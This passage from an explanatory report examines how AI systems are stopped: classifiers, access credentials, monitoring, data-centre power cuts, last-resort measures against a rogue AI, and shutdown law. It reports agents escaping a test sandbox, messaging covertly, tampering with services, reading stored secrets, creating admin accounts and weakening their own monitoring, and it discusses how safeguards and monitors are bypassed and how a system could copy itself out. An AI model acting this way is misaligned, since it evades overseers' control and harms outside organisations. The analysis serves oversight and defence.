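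A system can keep an ability after an expert's data is removed. The public model scored 76.0 for news writing although its developers had removed news articles from its training data, compared with 80.7 for the complete eight-expert model. The news expert improved a skill that other parts already had, so removing that expert would not have made the system safe if the skill had been dangerous.

All these designs also require developers to decide in advance what they might later want to remove. The company with the purchasing assistant could not remove the currency fault this way, because nobody reserved a place for it before training. Ward and colleagues' method requires less foresight, because it adds the removable weights after the model's main training, but it still needs a monitor that detects at least some of the bad behaviour while it is developing.

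### The classifier for Claude Fable 5

An added part can deal with a fault that nobody foresaw. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 already included classifiers that screen requests, but Amazon researchers found a way past them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company responded in June 2026 by training an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It announced this on 30 June, 18 days after a government order led it to suspend the model.

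When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic also found that several less capable models could already do what the technique had made Fable 5 do, so the gap it closed was fairly minor.

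The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, but even a small increase can affect many people. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses the technique, and the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would stop about 99 of the 100 that use the technique and about 5,000 additional harmless ones.

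Some of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so someone who gets slightly past the classifier will usually get answers only to the harmless requests inside the margin. The margin is larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so the user may still get a useful answer after a false alarm.

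Anthropic corrected a specific weakness in under three weeks by replacing one part of the system. It did not have to retrain the main model, so it avoided the side effects that Betley and colleagues found. It could also improve or withdraw the classifier later without changing the main model's weights. A company that runs its model as a service can patch the system around it.

The underlying model can still do everything it could do before. Approved users of Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, rely on the cybersecurity skills that Fable 5's classifiers block. A new way past the classifiers could expose those skills again, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such methods. Repeated attempts could also get past a safeguard with a 99% success rate. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried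 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). However, Anthropic reports that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. It also searches past use for signs of misuse, which makes repeated attempts riskier.

The classifier protects people only if requests have to pass through it. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without it, and anyone who downloaded an open-weight model could bypass a similar filter in the same way. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the dangerous modules before publishing a model's weights, which would leave much less for an attacker to recover.

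## Whether access limits hold, and how soon a breach is noticed

Anthropic's classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked one way of using the model's abilities without removing them. Access control similarly restricts what a model can do with files, networks and bank accounts. It lets people stop a harmful action without understanding or changing the model, provided the system has no other way to achieve the same result.

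### Keys for the purchasing assistant

If each part of the office purchasing assistant has its own account, the company can trace a fraudulent order to one part and shut out only that part. Giving all the parts one account would be simplest to set up, but the company could not tell from the logs which part had placed the order, and closing the account would stop them all. Many of OpenAI's research jobs likewise shared one credential for an internal service until July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on a breach that month.

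Each part should also have the fewest permissions its task needs. The search worker has to read suppliers' catalogues, but it doesn't need to send email or see the payment records. The company can run it in a sandbox that connects only to approved suppliers. The sandbox must also block indirect routes, because a worker without an internet connection can still reach the internet if it can pass requests to a server that has one. OpenAI now bars its high-risk research jobs from direct and indirect internet access.

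If a worker starts placing fraudulent orders worth $400 an hour, the company can stop the losses by revoking the gateway's payment credential, even before anyone knows what went wrong. The model keeps running, and the planner, workers and reviewer can still produce orders, but the payment service rejects them all. The company can issue a new credential once it has fixed the fault.

A revoked credential stops working at once only if the payment service checks whether it has been revoked. Otherwise it works until it expires, as a chip's operating licence does. The table shows the most the company could lose if the gateway renews its credential automatically until someone notices the fraud and stops the renewals.

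| | Credential lasts 1 hour | Credential lasts 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice after 1 hour | $800 | $10,000 |
| Staff notice after 7 days | $67,600 | $76,800 |

When staff notice quickly, the shorter credential reduces the maximum loss by 92%. When they take a week, it saves only 12%.

Companies can already buy software for this kind of stop. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it, but this must depend on what else the agent can access. If an agent could create new accounts, revoking its old credentials would do little to stop it. Perez wants to rule out this kind of bypass.

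Access limits also weaken over time. OpenAI's technical report warns that people often open gaps by accident, sometimes through several unrelated changes made over days or weeks. It recommends using several overlapping but independent controls, and AI agents that continually try to break them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and that about 700 of them joined the intrusion. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They did not examine OpenAI's investigation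 or response, so most public information about those comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI and its technical report give these dates:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nobody began a wider response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
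| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had tampered with a shared service | OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Nobody noticed that the agents' shared notes had reappeared | Testing continued |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by AI agents, without knowing whose they were | It had already revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected machines |
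| 19 July | OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own systems | It began stopping the tests that day |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion | It informed Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The people on call noticed something unusual and located the test causing it. They had the means to stop the test but did not decide to use them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

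When OpenAI responded in early July, the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. They fixed the weaknesses they had found in one service, and the same kind of testing resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 17 July it even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

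Hugging Face noticed its intrusion sooner. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to separate real warnings from the daily noise in its security data, and a combination of such warnings revealed the intrusion. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face had first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack.

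### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

Early the next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI blocked the cybersecurity test from running anywhere in the company. It also temporarily cut off all outbound network access from the research environment where the agents had been working.

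The intrusion mainly involved an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked down the weights. Two days later it stopped training and running the research model and any models derived from it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it.

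On 29 July OpenAI shut down one more checkpoint from the same family. This checkpoint had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI owned every machine involved and was searching for models of exactly this kind, but still needed ten days from the first alert to find and stop them all. To quarantine a model quickly, a company needs an accurate list of the model's copies before anything goes wrong.

### Thirty minutes to dismiss an alert

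US lawmakers called for an AI Kill Switch Act, according to Rep. Lieu's office, while OpenAI changed its own procedures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-stage monitoring system. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's written reasoning and its actions.

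OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after this system detects a concern. If the alert is one of the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 27 June, staff let the test continue without fully understanding what the agents were doing. Under the new rule, such doubt is a reason to stop. The rule would also have helped on 19 July. A pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

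Half an hour is still a long time for software that can take thousands of actions in a weekend, so OpenAI is building tools that end a test if staff do not answer an alert. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, and already uses a version of this in a product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the monitor for its Astra models automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but if software is connected directly to the model, the task ends.

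OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and it warns customers that the system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI also paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety. It did so partly because of the incident, but also because it had found that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Other research and product work continued.

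It is hard to tell how much sooner OpenAI would notice a breach now. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But it reached this conclusion after studying the incident and improving its monitors to recognise that kind of behaviour, and the next breach may look different.

Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks by an AI system. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time, 12 only sometimes, and 20 never. Agents may also interfere with monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its internal monitoring during routine work.

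### Ordinary failings or a losing battle

Some experts see the incident as a familiar kind of security failure. One told Scientific American that the AI had done what OpenAI asked and had not "gone rogue". In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools objects that describing an AI agent as acting on its own takes some of the pressure off the company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that closely watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

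A lot of evidence supports this view. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do at their most dangerous. It had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It also gave the agents tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI is now training models to stop and report a task that seems broken.

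The best evidence that better engineering would help comes from a test OpenAI created after the incident. The test measures how often a model tries to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI found that this rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. In its technical report, OpenAI describes a similar result for Codex, its coding agent, but calls those experiments preliminary. These results support the case for controlling AI through the replaceable parts around a model, because the improvement did not require new weights.

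Even a low rate of attempted break-ins can matter when many agents are running, as it does with ignored shutdown requests. If the production setup cut the share of agents that attempt a break-in from 50% to 0.5%, about 5 in every 1,000 would still try.

Most attempts to breach access limits might fail, and OpenAI says its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined. But one agent can affect many others. Wijk and colleagues found that a single agent started the main message board that roughly 1,200 agents later used.

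The production setup also does little to make tests safer if developers deliberately remove it to see what a model can do. Other organisations have had trouble in similar conditions. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found three Claude models had hacked real organisations during tests run by outside groups, and that a Meta model exploited a connected service after a badly configured sandbox gave it internet access. According to OpenAI, testers in a case at the UK's AI Security Institute had intentionally allowed internet access. Each of these mistakes can be fixed, but their number suggests that careful organisations will keep making them.

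Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks the problem will get worse. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she calls concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that a company can strengthen its sandboxes, but its agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will search hard for the remaining gaps. Writing for herself in Planned Obsolescence, she describes the incident as a major warning shot, and perhaps the last one.

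Cotra's investigation illustrates how hard it has become for people to follow what agents do. The three researchers had to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to read them, including one that had taken part in the hack. They don't believe that agent deceived them, but they can't confirm this.

Later events also support Cotra's view. Newsroom America relays a report from late September that OpenAI agents had again reached the public internet without permission, for the first time since the company took preventive measures. OpenAI had just paused training of its latest models again. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the earlier known cases came from a few models under flawed testing procedures that the company had since dropped. That reasonably explains what happened in May and June, but not a new failure under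 the revised procedures. The report also notes that, according to the Australian government, OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the country's national health-care system. Quick detection inside the company does little to help other victims until they are told.

However, Cotra's argument depends on future agents having the same motives, and OpenAI has some evidence that those motives can change. It gave models the hardest tasks from the original test, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests. Astra, which is much better at hacking, never did. OpenAI built this test around one known incident, so the result may not apply to other temptations. Still, it shows that a more capable model need not be more inclined to break its limits.

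The delays before 19 July had mostly ordinary causes, and the 30-minute rule is a sensible response. The failure of the isolation is more worrying, because the agents escaped an environment that OpenAI had tested beforehand. For an office assistant with little hacking skill and no reason to escape, separate accounts and a revocable payment credential are probably enough. A developer that tests its most capable models without their usual safeguards should expect the isolation to fail at some point, and should be able to stop the whole test within minutes.

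## Whether cutting the power would stop the system

If an AI system gets past its access limits, people can still cut off its electricity, and no program can run without power, whatever its capabilities or goals. The largest models run in data centres, buildings full of computers that are hard to hide because they can use as much electricity as a town. Barnett and colleagues therefore call shutdown relatively straightforward for a system confined to data centres. Cutting the power also works on any chip, whereas an operating licence works only on chips that check for one.

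Engineers design data centres to survive power cuts, and they design large online services to survive the loss of a whole data centre. Anyone who wants to stop an AI system by cutting the power has to overcome both protections and know where the system is running.

### How a data centre stays on

A large data centre can draw on several sources of power, and a complete cut has to deal with all of them.

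| Source | When it supplies the building | How long it can last | How people can cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | In normal operation | Indefinitely | Open a breaker at the site or the utility's substation |
| Batteries | Within a fraction of a second of a grid failure | Usually minutes | Use the emergency switch, or wait for them to run down |
| Diesel generators | Once they have started | As long as there is fuel | Stop the engines |
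| On-site gas turbines | All the time, at sites that have them | As long as gas arrives | Stop the turbines or close the gas supply |

Shalin Savalia, who works on data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the usual sequence in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026). When the grid voltage drops, an electronic switch operates in a fraction of one cycle of the alternating current (a full cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds on the US grid). The batteries take over, the generators receive a signal to start, and the computers keep running.

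On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure put one high-voltage line in Northern Virginia out of service, according to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. Data centres using about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of the demand on PJM's system, switched to backup power without warning. Their backup systems worked as the owners intended.

Data centres can run on backup power for hours. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes a similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand in 2024 in its *Incident Review Large Load Loss*. Savalia writes that most of that demand did not return for hours. Equipment inside the data centres had counted three voltage dips in quick succession and kept the buildings on backup power until someone reconnected them by hand.

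Backup systems sometimes fail. TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted* (2025) describes a site in Ohio where the batteries failed after the grid supply went down, which disrupted more than 20 services for over six hours. At a London site in October 2026, a control fault prevented the generators from taking over, and the computers ran on batteries until the charge ran out, according to Google Cloud (2026). People trying to stop a dangerous system can't count on such failures, so they would have to shut off the backup supplies themselves.

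Many computer rooms have a switch that cuts the power. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes one in its catalogue of security controls, which Open Security Architecture reproduces. Organisations that apply this control must be able to shut off power in an emergency, put the switch where authorised staff can reach it, and protect it from unauthorised use. Each organisation decides which equipment the switch covers, so it may not cut power to the whole building.

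### What Texas can disconnect

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires utilities to be able to cut the supply to large new users of electricity. It concerns ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid. When ERCOT is so short of electricity that some customers must lose their supply, it orders cuts known as firm load shed. Utility Dive reports that data centres and other large, non-critical users on the transmission grid must now accept these cuts. The Texas Utilities Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service* requires utilities to have a procedure for making them, with any necessary equipment in place before the customer connects.

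The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis C.S.S.B. 6* describes the version of the bill that a House committee approved. The equipment rule applies to customers connected after 31 December 2025 and exempts certain critical industrial and natural gas sites. In a shortage, ERCOT can also have utilities tell large customers to reduce their use or switch to their own backup generators.

Both choices relieve the grid equally, but only the first stops any computing. A data centre that loses all grid supply can start its generators and keep computing. The committee's version also offered faster connection to customers that brought enough of their own generation to power their whole site, which would make cutting the power from outside less effective.

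The law is still useful for stopping AI systems because it puts switches and procedures in place at large new sites. But Texas wrote it for electricity shortages, and it might not be lawful for officials to use the same switches against a dangerous AI system. They would also need someone at the site to turn off the generators.

### One known site

A system is easiest to stop by cutting the power if it runs in a single building whose location people know. A complete cut is possible. On 1 March 2026, objects struck an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates during Iranian missile and drone attacks and started a fire. Firefighters shut off both the grid supply and the generators, according to an AWS statement in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* reports that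 the strike happened at about 4:30 pm. More than five hours later, AWS was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on.

The firefighters had physical access, authority and an obvious reason to act. People stopping an AI system might have all three and still face a problem that the firefighters did not, which is that the system could copy itself elsewhere before the power went off. Suppose its weights take up one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits, and it can send 10 gigabits a second over the network:

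8,000 ÷ 10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

If staff cut the grid supply and then took half an hour to shut down the generators, the system would have time to send out two complete copies of itself. They should therefore disconnect the network first. OpenAI did this in July 2026, when it cut off outbound access from the research environment where its agents had been working.

A power cut also leaves the weights and any saved memory and session logs on the building's storage drives. When the power returns, ordinary recovery software might restart the system and resume its task. Someone has to keep the power off, or at least prevent the affected machines from restarting, until engineers have dealt with those files.

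Operators have good reason to hesitate before cutting power to a whole building, because other customers lose their services too. After the UAE strike, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank said its platforms and mobile app were unavailable. The bank attributed the outage to a wider regional disruption and did not directly blame AWS (Webhosting.today, *Fire and power cuts at an AWS data centre in the UAE*, 2026).

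Recovery can also take much longer than the cut. In July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage drop at a site in the Netherlands led to a cooling failure that interrupted three services for almost 15 hours, according to Google Cloud (2026). The AI cloud company Nebius had several unplanned power interruptions during maintenance in March 2026, and some of its machines and services did not restart cleanly, according to its *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026). These risks make it sensible to cut the whole building's power only if stopping one program or one row of machines isn't enough.

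### A service in several places

Cloud companies often run a service at several sites so that it can continue when one loses power. The AWS region in the UAE has three zones, each with its own power and network connections. After the firefighters cut the power in one zone, AWS moved traffic to the others.

VPNCentral's *AWS Middle East Outage Hits EC2 and Networking After Data Center Fire* (2026) reports that some customers could not move their network addresses away from the failed machines, and that the outage spread to a second zone. AWS released a fix for the address problem within about 14 hours. An AI service with working copies elsewhere would probably lose some capacity and unfinished tasks, and then continue.

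To stop such a service through its power supply, people have to cut every site. Suppose it runs at ten sites, and each one independently has a 95% chance of going dark within an hour. The chance that all ten do so is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

One site that stayed on could send fresh copies to the others when they came back.

If a single company controls all the copies and is willing to stop them, it doesn't need to cut the power. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from all users in June 2026, as Perez recounts, and the data centres stayed on. Cutting power is more useful if the company refuses to act or has lost control of its software. When several companies in different countries run the service, each cut needs people on site with access to the equipment, and any country that declines to take part can keep the service running.

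Cutting many sites at once could also damage the grid. During the July event in Virginia, the first data centres to disconnect removed 2,970 megawatts of demand. Generators were then producing more electricity than customers were using, and the voltage rose, which caused a second group of data centres, using 1,099 megawatts, to disconnect. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes.

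The grid coped well with a loss of that size. An emergency cut to every AI data centre in the region could be considerably larger, and grid operators would need enough warning to reduce generation at the same time. A secret, simultaneous cut that might leave an AI system less time to react would also leave operators less time to prepare.

### Copies on unknown machines

If a system has copied itself to unknown machines, people have to find them before they can stop it by cutting the power. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing the system through its IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. At best, this might lead to a few data centres. At worst, many copies would be running on home computers or on a botnet, a network of machines that an attacker has taken over, and Barnett and colleagues think finding them all could be effectively impossible.

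Electricity use would not reveal the copies, because running a model takes far less power than training one. The one-terabyte model in the earlier example would fit on 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 700 watts per chip, they would draw about 9 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. The committee's version of the Texas bill set a normal threshold of 75 megawatts for its rules on large users, more than 8,000 times as much.

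Cutting the power at one site would not stop an open-weight model after its developer has released it, because other people can run their own copies. If researchers found a dangerous fault in GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July 2026 intrusion, its developer could remove the official download, but the copies people already had would still work.

Unlike an escaped agent, each copy of an open-weight model has an owner who can switch it off, and most owners would have no reason to resist a sensible request. But a complete recall needs every owner to agree, including anyone who wants the model because of what it can do, and nobody has a full list of owners.

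Prevention is therefore more promising than searching afterwards. Barnett and colleagues propose that cloud companies, online banks and freelance-work sites check their customers' identities, so that a rogue system would find it harder to rent computers or earn money. They also list restricting models to particular hardware, but give this idea their lowest rating for technical readiness. Most of the plans they examined for halting dangerous AI depend on limiting the release of the most capable models, because control may become impossible once the weights have spread.

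### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice if prevention failed. Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, assumes that a hostile AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that it threatens the US government and humanity at large.

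The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, and the resulting pulses would produce damaging voltages in electronics below. Near the centre, the field could reach 50,000 volts per metre. A conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it.

Real damage would be very hard to predict. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the field about tenfold, and large data centres may have comparable protection. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions:

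(150,000,000 × 0.10) ÷ 100,000 = 150

The pulses could also destroy power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and respond with their own weapons. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable. He thinks that if officials know where the targets are, they would do better to cut power to a group of data centres or a region.

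Another possibility is to shut down the internet, to keep the AI from spreading further and to keep its copies from coordinating. Vermeer examines three ways of doing this:

- **Stop the directory.** The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its main servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all twelve shut down, most lookups would probably fail after a day. But an AI could store the numerical addresses and use them directly.
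- **Stop the routing.** Large network companies tell one another which routes data can take. If the biggest companies all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Many of these companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.
- **Disconnect the cables.** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. There are more than 1,000 other exchange points, as well as private cables and satellites, so a complete disconnection is not realistic.

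Each of these would seriously disrupt banking, public safety and other services that depend on the internet, and would leave the existing copies of the AI running. People would then have to find and remove those copies without using the internet to coordinate.

The remaining option is to send other AI systems against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread through networks and use up the computing resources the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. This option would do less direct damage than the other two measures. The hunters might also have whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI had only the machines it could break into.

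However, a system able to defeat a capable and adaptable opponent might also be hard to control, and restrictions that kept it under control might make it lose. People would rely on a second dangerous AI system to accept shutdown after the first had refused. Vermeer considers this option more likely to work than the others, but calls it highly speculative.

He concludes that existing tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries beforehand. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four RAND sessions in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants also wanted a response plan, and systems that could withstand such an attack, in place before any crisis began.

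Vermeer is pessimistic about stopping systems that have already spread, which is a strong reason to act while a system is still at one known site. His paper gives no reason to doubt that people could stop it there, because he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres.

### Shutting down in the right order

Even at a known site, a sudden power cut can be the wrong way to stop a system. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with one button, with a process plant, which has to shut down in sequence. In an oil refinery, pumps push oil through hot furnace tubes. If the pumps stop while the furnace is still burning, the oil overheats and the tubes can burst, so operators need to reduce the heat before they stop the flow.

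A nuclear reactor needs power even after it has shut down. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel continues to give off heat, at first about 6% or 7% of the reactor's full output. For a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, this is around 200 megawatts. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake. The tsunami that followed knocked out the power for cooling, and three reactor cores melted.

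An AI system that runs an essential service could present the same problem. NIST's guidance on emergency power, reproduced in *NIST 800-53v5*, warns that an unexpected loss of power to computers can cause injuries and deaths in some settings. Suppose an AI system controls a city's water pumps and begins to behave strangely. If the operator simply cut its power, pumps might stop or valves might stay open. A safer shutdown could go like this:

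1. Disconnect the AI system from outside networks, so that it cannot copy itself or call on other systems.
2. Transfer the pumps to conventional controls or to staff, and check that the water pressure is steady.
3. Revoke the AI system's access to the pumps.
4. Copy the logs to separate storage.
5. Cut the power, and keep it off until someone has approved a restart.

This plan is risky because the AI system still controls the pumps during the first two steps. A system that was merely faulty would probably do no extra harm in those minutes, but one that resisted shutdown could use that time to damage the pumps or threaten to. The operator would have to either cut the power suddenly or give a hostile system time to act.

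The water company can largely avoid this choice through modular design. The AI system could recommend pump settings while a simple, separate controller applied them and rejected any that would take the pressure outside safe limits. If the AI lost power, the controller would hold the last safe settings, so the company could cut the AI off immediately. Barnett and colleagues similarly recommend fail-safe mechanisms for power grids, stock markets and supply chains, so that a failure in one place does not spread.

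The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that such rules rarely specify what a safe state is. For the water company, it might mean keeping the pressure steady for a day without AI. The company could test this by switching the AI system off for a day every few months, when demand is low and engineers are standing by. If staff had forgotten how to run the pumps, they would find out while they could still turn the AI system back on.

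## Who may order a shutdown, and whether they would

A water company can switch off its own AI system for a day because nobody outside the company has to agree. When hundreds of millions of people use one model, its developer, its customers and several governments may all want to make the final decision on whether it runs.

Perez divides the shutdown decision into four questions: what people can stop and at which point, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. A better switch addresses only the first question, which is technical. Perez looked for answers to the other three in 40 AI governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what records to keep or when the system could run again.

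### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company received an order from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday. The order cited national security and told Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Within hours, it withdrew both models from all customers but kept its other models available.

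An order about foreign nationals became a shutdown for all users because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Knowing users' locations would not have helped, since the order covered a French engineer in Chicago but not an American in Paris. Anthropic could switch off each model separately, but nobody had built a way to switch one off only for certain nationalities.

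The government has not published the legal basis for the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely came from export rules that let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement by letter, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Sending model weights abroad is plainly an export. It is far from clear that remote use is one too, because Fable 5's customers send requests to Anthropic's servers and never receive the weights.

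The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says a trusted partner had shown a way past Fable 5's safeguards that made a cyber weapon workable. Sacks says officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

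If Sacks is right, a company kept a dangerous product on sale until the government forced it to stop, but if Anthropic is right, a false alarm shut down a major service. The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the technique was, since weaker models could do the same things, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with its improved classifier. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt warnings about serious ways to bypass their safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Perez points out that current rules on stopping AI barely cover this kind of staged restart.

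Users lost access to the models for 19 days. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies transatlantic relations, argues that the suspension hurt the people who defend computer systems, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground. The order may also have locked out some of the researchers best placed to repair the safeguards, because it covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

This is good evidence that a government can stop a leading commercial model within hours, even when the developer thinks the order is wrong. But Anthropic ran the service and was willing to obey, and nobody had to search for the models. The government feared what users might do with Fable 5 and did not claim that it was acting on its own. There is also no sign that the model tried to stay on. The episode is therefore very weak evidence about whether people could stop a system that resisted.

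### What the AI Kill Switch Act would add

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July to give the government clearer authority. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models, and they present the bill as a response to the June suspension and the Hugging Face intrusion.

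The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would cover a company that meets three conditions:

- It runs an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, or a product that contains such a system.
- It offers the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

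These conditions would leave out a start-up in the year it released its first powerful model, whatever the model could do. They might also leave out a developer that only published weights for others to download. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after, so it could close such gaps.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. There are four kinds:

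- A system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
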